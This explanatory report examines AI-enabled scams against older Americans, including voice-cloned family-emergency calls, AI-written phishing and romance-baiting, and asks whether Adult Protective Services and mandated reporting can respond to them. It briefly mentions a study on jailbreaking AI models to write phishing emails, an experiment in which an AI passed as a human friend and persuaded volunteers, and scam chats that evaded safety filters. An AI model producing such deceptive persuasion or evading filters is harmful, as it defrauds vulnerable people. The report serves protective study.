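# Mandatory Reporting and Adult Protective Services as a Model for Responding to AI-Enabled Scams Against Older People

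## What are Adult Protective Services, mandated reporters and AI-enabled scams?

Adult Protective Services (APS) are the state or county agencies in the United States that investigate reported abuse, neglect and exploitation of older or disabled adults and offer them services. Every state has APS and mandated reporters, who are people or firms required by law to report suspected abuse or exploitation. Together, the agencies and the reporting laws form the main public response to the mistreatment of older Americans, including the theft of their money. AI-enabled scams are a much newer way of taking that money, in which generative AI produces the voice, image, text or conversation that deceives the victim. The APS and mandated reporting system has nearly five decades of experience, so it is an obvious place to look for evidence on what reporting and investigation can do about these scams.

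One of the earliest known cases is that of Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer. Schildhorn (2023), in *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, described a phone call he took in February 2020 while driving to work. He heard what sounded like his son Brett, crying, who said that he had hit a pregnant woman's car and been arrested, and that his father must ring a public defender called Barry Goldstein. A man using that name rang before Schildhorn could. A supposed court clerk then confirmed the case number and the bail, and "Goldstein" offered to post a bond if Schildhorn sent him $9,000 through a kiosk, which Schildhorn later learned was a bitcoin machine. Goldstein said he was leaving for the airport in two hours. On the way to the bank, Schildhorn rang his daughter-in-law, who alerted his son's office. Minutes later Brett appeared on a video call, unhurt.

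Schildhorn lost nothing, so the Senate Special Committee on Aging's hearing record, *Modern Scams* (2024), lists him as an "Intended Scam Victim". He thought the cadence was exactly his son's and concluded that AI had cloned the voice, but he offered no technical analysis. In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), Ferraro, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, called the case the earliest example he knew of in which fraudsters used a deepfake to impersonate a victim's relative.

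Other people have paid. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) describes Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old Floridian who handed $15,000 in cash to a courier after hearing her daughter's voice describe a car accident. In May 2026 a caller told a Californian, Deborah Del Mastro, that a drug cartel was holding her daughter, and put a weeping voice on the line. In *The Worst Day of My Life*, Del Mastro (2026) recounts five and a half hours on the phone, during which she and her husband sent $5,400 to Mexico from shop counters. The voice was probably cloned, but here too this has not been proven, and Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, describes the use of AI only as "suspected".

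### The terms

Elder financial exploitation is anyone's illegal or improper use of an older person's money or property. Both a nephew who misuses a power of attorney and the scammer who calls himself Barry Goldstein commit it. Stranger fraud is such exploitation by someone with no prior real-life relationship to the victim. An online sweetheart whom the victim has never met in person counts as a stranger, even after a year of daily messages.

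Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to synthesise speech that sounds like them. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, the usual system links separate neural networks in sequence. The first extracts the speaker's characteristics, such as tone and accent, from the recording. The next uses those characteristics to turn text into speech, and the last converts the result into a realistic sound wave. A few seconds of publicly available audio can be enough to clone a voice.

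A family-emergency call may use the cloned voice only briefly. The supposed Brett spoke a few sentences before the police supposedly took his phone. The rest of the scam relied on the lawyer, the clerk and the deadline, none of which required AI. The voice gave the victim a reason to believe at once that the person in trouble was their own child, which such callers used to lack.

Scammers can also use AI-generated text and video in slower scams, such as fake romances. A language model can write fluent replies for the scammer to send, and images of invented or real people can make the correspondent look real. The Senate committee describes a 66-year-old Californian, Abigail Ruvalcaba, who believed from messages and videos that she was in a relationship with the actor Steve Burton. She sent the scammer more than $81,000, then sold her home and transferred most of the proceeds.

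APS is a social service. The Congressional Research Service's *Adult Protective Services* (2026) reports that states differ in whom the agencies serve: 35 states cover adults of any age with a disability, 13 cover younger disabled people and everyone over 60 or 65, and a few cover only older adults. Help is voluntary unless a court finds that the person cannot make sound decisions about their own health and safety. The Administration for Community Living's *Adult Protective Services* (2024), which sets the first binding federal standards for these agencies, says that an APS finding has no civil or criminal force. Caseworkers who suspect a crime refer it to the police.

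Anyone may report to APS voluntarily. Mandates are meant for people who might otherwise keep quiet. *Mandated Reporting of Elder Abuse* (Kohn, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives some understandable reasons for not reporting: the extra work, the risk to a relationship with the victim or suspected abuser, and the fear that the official response will do more harm than good. A mandate may matter most where the victim cannot make a report or does not recognise the mistreatment as wrong. Sixteen states require nearly everyone to report, while most of the others name specific occupations, typically doctors, social workers and police officers, and often finance workers.

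### Where the reporting laws came from

Protective services are older than the idea of elder abuse. Jackson (2016), in *The shifting conceptualization of elder abuse in the United States*, traces them to the 1950s, when welfare officials noticed growing numbers of older people who were living alone, in poverty and unable to look after themselves. Professionals later called this self-neglect. The new "protective services units" responded with social services and, often, with a nursing home or guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to make decisions for a person who lacks the capacity to make them.

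Early results were poor. Wolf (2003), in *Elder Abuse and Neglect*, recalls a Cleveland project that compared older people under protective services with a matched group who received traditional services; those under protection died and entered nursing homes at higher rates. Congress went ahead anyway and wrote protective services into the Social Security Act in the mid-1970s. (Wolf and Jackson both describe the amendment as a requirement on states. The Administration for Community Living describes it as permission to spend federal money on APS, a rather weaker thing.)

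States modelled their elder abuse laws on their child protection laws, Jackson writes. Doctors described "battered child syndrome" in 1962, and by 1967 every state had made reporting of suspected child abuse mandatory. When researchers and congressional witnesses began to speak of battered parents and grandparents in the late 1970s, legislators had a template they believed was working, and they hoped that using it would bring federal funds. They also had protective services units that needed a purpose. According to Jackson, some states merely relabelled "adults in need of protective services" as victims of abuse. Jackson's view is that nobody gave much thought to whether the protective services model suited elder abuse.

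The laws spread almost as quickly as their predecessors had. Sixteen states adopted mandatory reporting of elder abuse between 1977 and 1980, by Kohn and colleagues' count, and forty-two states and the District of Columbia had it by 1990. *Effectiveness of Reporting Laws and Other Factors* (McDonald, 1991), testimony from the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, gives the same total as of November 1990. The other eight states left reporting voluntary.

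Lawmakers chose to copy the child abuse laws for elder abuse. Jackson notes that campaigners for battered women in the same years avoided mandatory reporting because they thought it dangerous for the women and paternalistic. Like a battered woman, and unlike a child, an older person who is being robbed is an adult with the right to make decisions that others think unwise.

In the 1990s, police and prosecutors took a larger role in elder abuse cases. In this one respect, the response came to resemble that for domestic violence, and attention turned to the abuser. But the reporting laws and agencies did not change, and prosecution fit poorly with them because, as Wolf observed, many older people do not want to bring charges against their own children or grandchildren.

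### Five steps from suspicion to repair

For a report to do an older person any good, five things have to happen.

1. Someone notices. A nurse sees a bruise, or a bank teller sees a withdrawal that does not fit the customer.
2. That person reports the suspicion, usually to an APS hotline.
3. The agency investigates. It first decides whether the report meets the state's criteria, a decision that caseworkers call screening. If it does, an investigator tries to establish whether abuse occurred and what the person needs. An allegation that the investigation supports is "substantiated".
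4. The agency protects. It may arrange services or refer the case to the police. A victim with decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, can usually refuse the services.
5. The harm is repaired, so far as it can be, through treatment or support or the return of the money.

APS has the least control over repairing the harm. Its findings are not binding, so substantiating a theft does not by itself oblige anyone to repay the victim. A court must order restitution or the perpetrator must agree to pay it, and either way someone has to find the perpetrator first.

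Schildhorn's experience shows how a case can be noticed and reported but go no further. A lawyer friend told him that the story did not sound right, and his family exposed the lie before he lost any money. He then called the Philadelphia police and the FBI while Goldstein was still texting him. The police declined to act because he had lost no money. The FBI told him that the callers used burner phones and that nobody could recover bitcoin after payment. Without an investigation, his reports led to neither protection nor repair, and the scheme continued. Schildhorn told the committee that after a newspaper ran his story, he heard from 20 to 25 people around the country who had lost money to "Barry Goldstein".

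He understandably went to law enforcement rather than APS, since a practising lawyer on his way to the office does not seem like someone who would be a client of protective services.

### What the original model took for granted

That mismatch arose because legislators designed the system for vulnerable victims. The protective services that Congress backed in the 1970s were for people with mental or physical impairments who could not manage on their own. Most states still require a report only if the suspected victim has a disability or some other limiting condition, though a substantial minority use age alone as the criterion. The caseload reflects this origin. In fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, APS programmes counted more victims of self-neglect than of all other kinds of maltreatment combined. Some targets of AI-enabled scams are frail and fit the legislators'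 assumption. But scammers who clone a voice exploit a parent's fear for their child, which is not an impairment, and Schildhorn had handled fraud cases himself.

Legislators also pictured a perpetrator who knew the victim and was close at hand. Wolf writes that the image that won over Congress and the press was of an impaired elderly parent in the care of an adult who could not cope with the strain. The remedy followed from this image. If exhausted carers are the problem, respite care and other help at home should reduce the abuse, and a caseworker who visits the house will probably meet both the carer and the parent.

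This assumption was more evident in the picture of abuse and the services offered than in the wording of the statutes; Wolf doubted that state laws mentioned the perpetrator at all. The federal government made it explicit in 2023, when it proposed its first rules for APS. The *Template Comment Table* (2023) from NAPSA, the agencies' professional association, shows that the draft limited adult maltreatment to harm "from a perpetrator with whom they have a trust relationship". The definition now in force, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, omits those words. Federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, still require each state to define which alleged perpetrators its agency investigates.

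Voice cloning makes the phrase "trust relationship" unclear. Brightwell acted on her close and genuine relationship with her daughter, but the perpetrator had no part in that relationship and only cloned the daughter's voice. Under the older view, a caseworker who heard that an 82-year-old had given away $15,000 at her daughter's request would have good reason to investigate the daughter.

The remaining assumption, which is implicit, is that the harm goes on long enough for someone to interrupt it. Kohn and colleagues describe reports as a way to alert authorities who can step in and prevent future harm, which presupposes that some harm is still to come. Neglect by a carer fits this assumption well because it will probably continue, as do a relative's withdrawals from a bank account month after month. Schildhorn's calls, however, were over in minutes. Del Mastro's ordeal lasted most of a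 working day, which was long enough for a shop assistant to have stopped a payment but hardly long enough for an agency to open a file.

Romance and investment frauds, however, can run for weeks or months, and the FBI has shown that outsiders can intervene while they are under way. Its Operation Level Up, which searches complaints for signs of cryptocurrency investment fraud (with or without AI), had warned more than 8,100 people by the end of 2025, according to the Senate Special Committee on Aging. Of those the FBI contacted, 77 percent did not know they were being scammed.

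## How much does AI add to fraud against older people?

In 2025, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 1.6 percent of the complaints older Americans filed with the FBI's internet crime centre and 4.5 percent of the losses they reported. Neither share measures how much AI adds to fraud, because most victims cannot tell whether a scammer used AI, and a scam that used it might have worked without it. Experiments show that AI can write deceptive messages about as well as skilled people can, and that most listeners mistake a cloned voice for the real person's. But researchers cannot take participants' money, so they count clicks and answers instead, and estimating dollar losses from those counts is still guesswork.

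### What victims report

People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025 and reported losing $7.748 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. Complaints rose by 37 percent from 2024 and losses by 59 percent. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* mistakenly gives 37 percent as the rise in losses. The IC3 totals exclude people who did not state their age, which was missing from about a fifth of all complaints.

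Complaints from older people about phishing and spoofing, in which scammers pose as a legitimate company by message or phone, more than doubled from 23,252 to 48,064. This was nearly half of the rise in all their complaints, but phishing cost the complainants only $77 million. Most of the increase in older people's losses came from investment fraud, which cost them $3.52 billion, up from $1.83 billion.

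In 2025 the FBI also began to mark complaints as "AI related". The shares in this table are calculated from its totals.

| IC3 complaints, 2025 | All | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, age 60 and over | 201,266 | 3,143 | 1.6% |
| Losses, age 60 and over | $7.748 billion | $352 million | 4.5% |
| Complaints, all ages | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Losses, all ages | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

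Older people whose complaints mentioned AI lost about $112,000 on average, nearly three times the $38,500 average for all complaints from that age group. That gap can't be attributed to AI alone, because mentions of AI cluster in investment fraud, which is expensive with or without it. Across all ages, investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Within investment fraud, the gap is much smaller, with complaints that mention AI averaging about $145,000, against $118,500 for investment complaints as a whole.

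The FBI has no earlier figures on AI, so these can't show a trend, but they do allow a rough check on whether AI is behind the surge in older people's losses. Those losses grew by almost $2.9 billion in a year. Even if there had been no AI-related losses in 2024, the $352 million would account for only about an eighth of the increase. AI could explain most of the surge only if scammers also used it in a great many cases where the victim never mentioned it, which is quite likely.

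Voice cloning accounts for a very small part of the reported losses. The FBI puts losses to family-emergency calls, which it terms "distress" scams, at just over $5 million. This figure has no age breakdown, and it is unclear whether it covers only cases involving AI. Even if every dollar came from someone over 60 who had heard a cloned voice, it would be 1.4 percent of older people's AI-related losses and less than 0.1 percent of all their losses. The total equals about 330 losses the size of Sharon Brightwell's. Most of the reported losses come from fake investments, which scammers promote with AI-generated videos of celebrities and chat messages written with a model's help, although calls like the one Brightwell received dominate the hearings and news reports.

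### Why the count misleads in both directions

The FBI classifies a complaint as "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. A complaint from Deborah Del Mastro would have added her $5,400 to the AI-related total only if she had written that she thought the weeping voice was an AI clone.

This probably leads to a huge undercount of how often scammers use AI. A text message doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. Most of the people the FBI contacted through Operation Level Up did not know they were being scammed, let alone how.

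Interviews with scammers support the same conclusion. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficked workers, from "romance-baiting" operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. In these scams, the scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The interviewers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Yet only 6 percent of the investment complaints that the FBI received in 2025, and under 3 percent of the romance complaints, mentioned AI. The 34 are not a random sample of scammers, and plenty of investment fraud is unrelated to these groups. Still, the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile unless most victims of AI-assisted scams did not know that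 AI was involved.

The FBI draws the same conclusion from its own data alone. Of more than $8 billion in investment losses, $632 million had a reported link to AI, which the FBI takes as showing that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the reported share would also be small if most investment scammers did not use AI. The interviews make the FBI's explanation the more likely one.

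The count can also be too high. A victim's guess that a voice was cloned counts the same as proof, and people who have read about voice cloning may well suspect it when the caller was actually an accomplice sobbing on a bad line. Someone who invested in a bogus fund advertised as using AI to trade presumably counts too, although the AI may never have existed.

AI can also be involved in a scam without adding to the loss. Suppose a scammer writes to a widower every day for three months, uses a language model to tidy the English in each message, and takes $80,000. The scammer might have taken the same amount without AI, because people ran romance scams successfully for years without it. The amount that AI adds is the difference between what scammers take now and what they would have taken without it, which no complaint form can capture. That difference could be less than $352 million a year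 or many times more.

### How much goes unreported

Most victims do not report fraud, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tries to account for unreported losses in a yearly report to Congress. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives the latest figures, which the agency published in October 2026. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, five times the 2020 figure. The FTC estimates that their true losses were between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion.

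The FTC calculates this range by adjusting reported losses for under-reporting, and the result depends heavily on the method. Older victims report roughly 23 cents of every dollar they lose under the lowest estimate, and two and a half cents under the highest. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that the scale of under-reporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

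High losses matter so much because they make up most of the reported total. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), only 6 percent of older victims who reported a loss (6,769 people) lost $100,000 or more, but they account for 70 percent of the total, or about $2.1 billion. The true sum for this group is not far above $2.1 billion if nearly everyone who loses that much reports it, but it is $84 billion if only one dollar in forty is reported. Both are plausible, because people who have lost their retirement savings have a strong reason to go to the authorities but may also be the most ashamed.

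The bottom of the range looks too low. Older people told the FBI of $7.7 billion in losses in the same year, so if the true total were $13.3 billion, one federal agency would already be hearing about more than half of it. (The comparison is imperfect. The FBI's total includes some crimes against businesses, such as fraudulent payment requests sent by email, where the person filing the complaint was over 60. Nor should anyone add the FBI's and FTC's totals together, because the FTC's database also takes in reports from law enforcement agencies.)

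None of this separates AI-enabled fraud from other fraud. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) gives a separate estimate of $6.3 billion for the true cost of AI-enabled fraud across all ages, but this is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by about 7.1. The group's estimates for all online crime and for cryptocurrency are also about 7.1 times the FBI's totals. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that people report AI-enabled fraud as readily as any other kind. The problems with the FBI's label also carry over, and any error they cause in the FBI's figure is multiplied by about seven.

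### What AI changes for the scammer

AI might make fraud more productive by lowering the cost of each attempt, tailoring the message to the target, removing the language barrier, imitating someone the victim knows, or keeping up a long conversation without human labour. Researchers have run experiments on deceptive emails, cloned voices and long conversations. Claims about cost and language rest mainly on interviews and on reasoning about how the technology works.

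#### Written messages

The most direct test on older people is a phishing experiment. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, who had agreed to join a study of email behaviour. Over a few days, each volunteer received one to three phishing emails written by commercial AI models, 268 in all. A web server recorded that 12 people, or 11 percent, clicked on the link. Given the sample size, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 18 percent.

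This shows that AI-written phishing can fool some older people. It does not show that AI made the emails more effective, because nobody received a human-written email for comparison. Clicking a link also does not necessarily mean losing money. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but that his bank had declined the transaction. The 11 percent may be too low, though, because people who know they are in a study of email are likely to be more careful than usual.

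An earlier experiment has the missing comparison, though it was not designed to test older people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) covers spear phishing emails, which are tailored to the individual recipient. Emails written by human experts and emails produced by AI without human help each drew clicks from 54 percent of recipients. The rate rose only to 56 percent when a person corrected the AI's work. It was 12 percent for the control group's emails.

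The AI matched the experts' click rate but did not beat it. Tailoring a message evidently helps a great deal, but skilled con artists could always do that. With AI, a con artist no longer needs the skill, or the time to research each target. If a tailored email costs almost nothing to produce, a scammer can send one to everybody, including people who would never have been worth an expert's time. The click rates were measured, but it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that criminals now send far more tailored messages to older people and take more money as a result.

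#### Voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) provide the best evidence in hand on cloned voices in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from just two recordings of each, then ran two listening tests.

In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both had the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80 percent of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same person" only 11 percent of the time, so listeners were not simply saying yes to every pair. In the second test, another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of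 the real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The listener's age made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the common assumption that older people are easier to fool, because the average listener was 35 and probably few were over 60.

A cloned voice could be easier or harder to detect in a family-emergency call than in this experiment. The listeners were judging strangers, while a mother has heard her daughter's voice for decades and might notice something wrong. But the listeners in the second test knew that some of the voices were fake and had nothing to do but listen. A frightened parent who is driving would find it harder to detect a fake, and Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse outside the laboratory. They also thought that AI voices would soon be indistinguishable from real ones, and the clones they tested date from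 2024.

Listeners were better at telling real voices from clones when the clips were longer, so the researchers suggest asking callers open-ended questions to keep them talking. The advice is sensible, but there is little chance to follow it in a call like Schildhorn's, where a "lawyer" soon takes over from the "son".

To determine what voice cloning adds to these scams, we would need to know how many more people pay when the voice sounds like their relative's. The experiment was not designed to measure that. Even before voice cloning, fraudsters were collecting money from grandparents by using a stranger's voice and blaming a bad connection.

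#### Long conversations

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could win someone's trust over time. They told volunteers they would text with two people for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, but one of the two was an AI system. At the end, the volunteers rated how much they trusted each partner, and each partner tried to persuade them to install a harmless app.

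Twenty-two people completed the study. They trusted the AI more than the human, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time if they trusted both equally. About ten people (46 percent) installed the app that the AI recommended, while about four (18 percent) installed the one the human recommended. They also sent the AI most of their messages. One volunteer called it a very good listener, and another described its company as "almost addictive".

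These results are striking, but the comparison favors the AI. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat. The two partners also recommended different apps, with different pretexts. The volunteers ranged in age from 18 to over 65, so the experiment did not test older people in particular, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment does show that a model, even one that has since been superseded, could pass as a human friend for a week with people who had no reason to suspect it. The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three automated safety filters, which flagged none of them, probably because such conversations look like harmless friendly chat until somebody asks for money.

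#### Language and cost

Scammers' use of AI to overcome the language barrier is well documented, but its effect is not. At least three-quarters of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI described using language tools to translate messages, polish their tone or draft replies. The languages included Spanish, French and Arabic. Clumsy English used to be a warning sign, and losing it has presumably cost some people money, but no experiment described here measured how much.

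None of the insiders in the same interviews reported that anyone had automated a scam from start to finish. They said this was because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for the model. Conversation, which seems an obvious job to automate, makes up most of the work in romance-baiting. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff only made contact with targets and built trust. The insiders also said that bosses reserved the final stage, where the victim hands over large sums, for their most experienced people, and the researchers expect this to continue.

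Those interviews ended in 2025, and price alone is not a very reassuring barrier. Price also affects who gets targeted. Because each conversation ties up a worker for weeks, operators currently drop people who seem sceptical, reply slowly or have too little money. If a model could carry on the same conversation for a few dollars, operators would have no reason to drop them, and older people with modest savings would become worth pursuing.

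## What happens to a report, and are scams by strangers accepted?

Whether Adult Protective Services will investigate a scam by a stranger depends on where the victim lives. Some state agencies take these cases, some take them only if the victim has a disability, and some leave them to the police. A 2024 federal rule includes online scammers in the national definition of financial exploitation, but a state can comply by referring the report elsewhere. In fiscal year 2023, the agencies accepted 58 percent of all the reports they received, and they confirmed maltreatment or self-neglect for about a third of the people they investigated.

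### Who must report, and about whom

Suppose a neighbour had heard that Sharon Brightwell gave a courier $15,000 in cash. Brightwell lives in Florida, one of the sixteen states that require nearly everyone to report. The Florida statute, which Kohn and colleagues quote, requires any person with reasonable cause to suspect that someone has exploited a "vulnerable adult" to report it immediately. So the neighbour would have had a legal duty to call the state, but only if an 82-year-old who believed a convincing voice counts as vulnerable.

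In Pennsylvania, where Gary Schildhorn took his call, the neighbour would have had no duty at all. Only the staff and administrators of home health agencies, adult day centres and nursing homes must report there, and only physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect by a caretaker. Theft is not on the list. New York's general law binds only social services officials who believe that someone has committed a crime against a person receiving services, although separate rules cover residents of some care facilities. Both states take voluntary reports, and plenty of people make them. Pennsylvania completed 48,705 investigations in fiscal 2023, more than any state except California and Texas. (Whether a broad mandate makes older people safer is another matter.)

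The remaining states list the occupations that must report. Nearly all of the lists include healthcare workers, and some include animal control officers. Four of these states include lawyers. Twenty include at least some financial firms, but coverage of the industry varies a lot. California requires every officer and employee of a financial institution to report, while Vermont requires it of brokers, investment advisers and their supervisors. In South Carolina, a financial institution must report when it declines a transaction or puts it on hold, so that provision doesn't require a report from a bank that completes the transaction without a hold.

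The laws also differ in whom they cover. Rhode Island and North Carolina both require everyone to report, but Rhode Island's law covers anyone aged 60 or over, while North Carolina's covers a "disabled adult" who needs protective services. If a healthy 70-year-old wires her savings to a fake investment platform, anyone in Rhode Island who learns of it must report it, but nobody in North Carolina has to. Many states fall in between, because about a third of those that require a disability or similar condition count "infirmities of aging" or something similar.

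Kohn and colleagues found that state laws overwhelmingly require reports of past abuse even when no further abuse is expected, though Illinois limits the duty to abuse within the previous twelve months. This matters for family-emergency scams because the loss is usually complete before an outsider hears of it. Wisconsin is unusual in letting professionals decide not to report if they believe a report would not be in the older person's best interest, provided they write down why.

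### Immunity for speaking, penalties for silence

People who make reports risk offending a customer, a patient or a patient's relative, so legislators commonly protect those who report in good faith from being sued. New York offers this protection even though it requires very few people to report. The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 gives similar protection to financial firms and their eligible employees who report suspected exploitation of people aged 65 or over.

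A mandated reporter who fails to report can lose a professional licence, be convicted of a crime or face a civil judgment, but this rarely happens. Over about ten years, prosecutors in Iowa brought four charges of failing to report abuse of a dependent adult. Courts dismissed three, and the fourth ended in a fine. Kohn and her eight co-authors, a group that includes lawyers, doctors and a former federal official on ageing, personally knew of no one who had lost a licence for not reporting.

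Civil suits are a more realistic threat in some states. Minnesota's statute expressly allows a vulnerable adult to sue a mandated reporter who failed to report. In *Kim v. Lakeside Adult Family Home* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court inferred a similar right from a statute that does not mention one, reasoning that legislators would not have granted immunity to good-faith reporters unless reporters could otherwise be liable. A customer who loses money to a scammer would probably want to sue the bank, but courts in California and Rhode Island have refused to let customers use the reporting law this way. The California court held that a bank's duty to report does not set the standard of care in a negligence claim.

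### From the hotline to a closed case

Most reports reach APS by phone. The hotline worker asks about the alleged victim, the alleged perpetrator, the place and the type of maltreatment, according to the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023*, which compiles data from every state. At screening, the agency accepts the report, refers it to another body or closes it, sometimes after giving the caller information that might help.

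If the agency accepts the report, an investigator contacts the person, checks for emergencies, and looks at their health, finances, home and sources of support. The investigator may also interview relatives, friends and service providers, though agencies try to limit this to protect the person's privacy. The agency then makes a finding. Two-thirds of programmes use a "preponderance of evidence" standard, meaning the allegation must be more likely true than not. The agency then proposes a service plan, which usually needs the person's agreement, and refers suspected crimes to the police.

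The Congressional Research Service summarises the national figures for fiscal 2023, the latest available. The table gives the underlying counts, and the last count is calculated from the percentage.

| Stage, fiscal 2023 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,531,766 | |
| Reports accepted for investigation | 885,267 | 58% of reports |
| People investigated | 876,236 | |
| People with a substantiated finding | 303,338 | 35% of people investigated |
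| Victims who received services | about 138,000 | 46% of those with a finding |

For every hundred reports, roughly twenty people have a substantiated finding, and nine have a substantiated finding and receive services. The counts come from slightly different sets of states, and one person can appear more than once. The figure of nine understates how many people get help, because most states also help people whose allegations they could not substantiate, and 39 percent of clients received services. Some of the people who received no services had turned them down.

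These figures leave out people whom nobody reports. *Many elder abuse cases go unreported in Michigan* (Gonzalez, 2026) states that more than 73,000 older adults in the state are victims of abuse. Michigan's APS programme substantiated findings for 8,855 people of all ages in fiscal 2023, mostly for self-neglect.

Professionals made 57 percent of the reports that agencies investigated, relatives made 14 percent, and victims themselves made under 5 percent. At the FBI's complaint centre, by contrast, people mostly report their own losses. Receiving reports from others should give APS an advantage in long-running scams, unless nobody but the victim sees the scam. A victim who still believes in a fake romance will not complain to the FBI, but a worried bank employee might call a hotline.

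Agencies usually start investigations quickly but take weeks to finish them. They began 61 percent of investigations within a day of the report and 95 percent within a week. The median investigation then took 36 days, ranging from 7 days in Idaho to 113 in Washington. That pace may be fast enough to investigate a nephew's use of a power of attorney, but it is too slow to stop a bank transfer.

### Money and staff

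States estimated that they spent about $480 million from all sources on APS in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. About 30 percent came from a general federal grant for social services, which states can spend on many other things. Federal money specifically for elder justice and APS was $30 million in fiscal 2026, unchanged since 2023. Pandemic relief laws added $188 million in each of fiscal 2021 and 2022.

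Dividing the 2022 spending by the 2023 caseload gives roughly $550 per investigation. That has to cover the hotline, the investigator, the supervisor and any services the agency buys. Fifty-two programmes reported a combined total of just over 9,000 full-time hotline workers and investigators, or one for about every 96 investigations a year.

About 24 percent of APS investigations, or roughly 206,000 a year, involve an allegation of exploitation. People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI in 2025. If APS had to investigate all of those complaints too, its exploitation caseload would nearly double, assuming little overlap between the two groups. Many of the complaints concern phishing messages that cost the person nothing, so a sensible agency would screen out a lot of them. Even so, its existing caseload gives APS an obvious reason to leave scams by strangers to the police.

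### What the 2024 rule requires

Until 2024, states ran APS under their own laws and voluntary federal guidelines. The Administration for Community Living then replaced the guidelines with minimum standards for states that accept federal grants under the Elder Justice Act, which every state does. The rule took effect in June 2024, but states have until May 8, 2028 to comply. The agency had proposed three years but allowed four after states objected that they would need to change statutes, retrain staff and rebuild computer systems. A state that cannot meet the deadline may ask for more time under a corrective action plan.

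The rule requires states to sort reports by whether they involve an immediate risk of death, irreparable harm, or "significant loss of income, assets, or resources". States must respond to immediate risks within 24 hours and to all other reports within seven days. A scam in progress can therefore qualify for the 24-hour response on financial grounds alone.

Several rules make the 24-hour deadline easier to meet. A state has to accept reports at all hours, but it can use a web form or a recorded line, and the 24 hours begin when staff retrieve the report. The police or another emergency service may respond instead of a caseworker. Many states still objected to the deadline because they lacked the staff to meet it.

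A response within a day could save most of the victim's money in a fake romance that has been going on for months, but it would come far too late for a family-emergency call, which is over within hours.

The federal government has only weak means of enforcing all this. A state that does not comply may lose its grant. Congress put $15 million into these grants in 2023, and overall funding has not changed since. Each state must get at least 0.75 percent of the total, so the smallest states have little more than $112,000 a year at stake. A legislature could reasonably decide that changing its law would cost more than losing the grant.

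### The "trust relationship" that came and went

The National Adult Protective Services Association's *Comparison of ACL's proposed APS rule (with 9/12/2023) with finalized APS rule* (2024) shows that the draft rule required a "trust relationship" between victim and perpetrator. The draft defined this as a rational expectation that a relative, friend, caregiver or other person with an existing relationship can or should protect the adult's interests or provide care. Barry Goldstein, the invented public defender, would not have met that definition. The final rule omits both the requirement and the definition.

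The Administration for Community Living explained the reversal by saying that it wanted to set a minimum every state could meet without a large increase in cases, and that it had never meant to stop states from investigating strangers. It chose exploitation by trusted people for that minimum because it considered the abuse of power in those cases particularly egregious.

Nearly all the state agencies that commented opposed the condition. Many commenters said that it might stop APS from investigating online and phone scams. Some feared that victims would get no help if APS sent them to other services, which in some places are scarce or do not exist. Others objected that a hotline worker with a few facts from a worried caller often cannot tell what relationship the parties have. The draft also relied on "social conventions" to decide who owes whom protection, and those vary between cultures.

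The federal agency endorsed the practical objection, agreeing that determining whether a trust relationship existed could be burdensome, particularly at intake, and might have unintended consequences. Voice cloning strengthens this objection, because a case like Brightwell's would at first look like exploitation by her daughter.

The agency was also asked whether financial exploitation extends beyond relatives and carers, and it answered in its explanation that "an internet scammer may be the perpetrator". The definition covers fraudulent or improper acts by "a person" who uses an adult's resources for gain, and it lists carers and fiduciaries only as examples.

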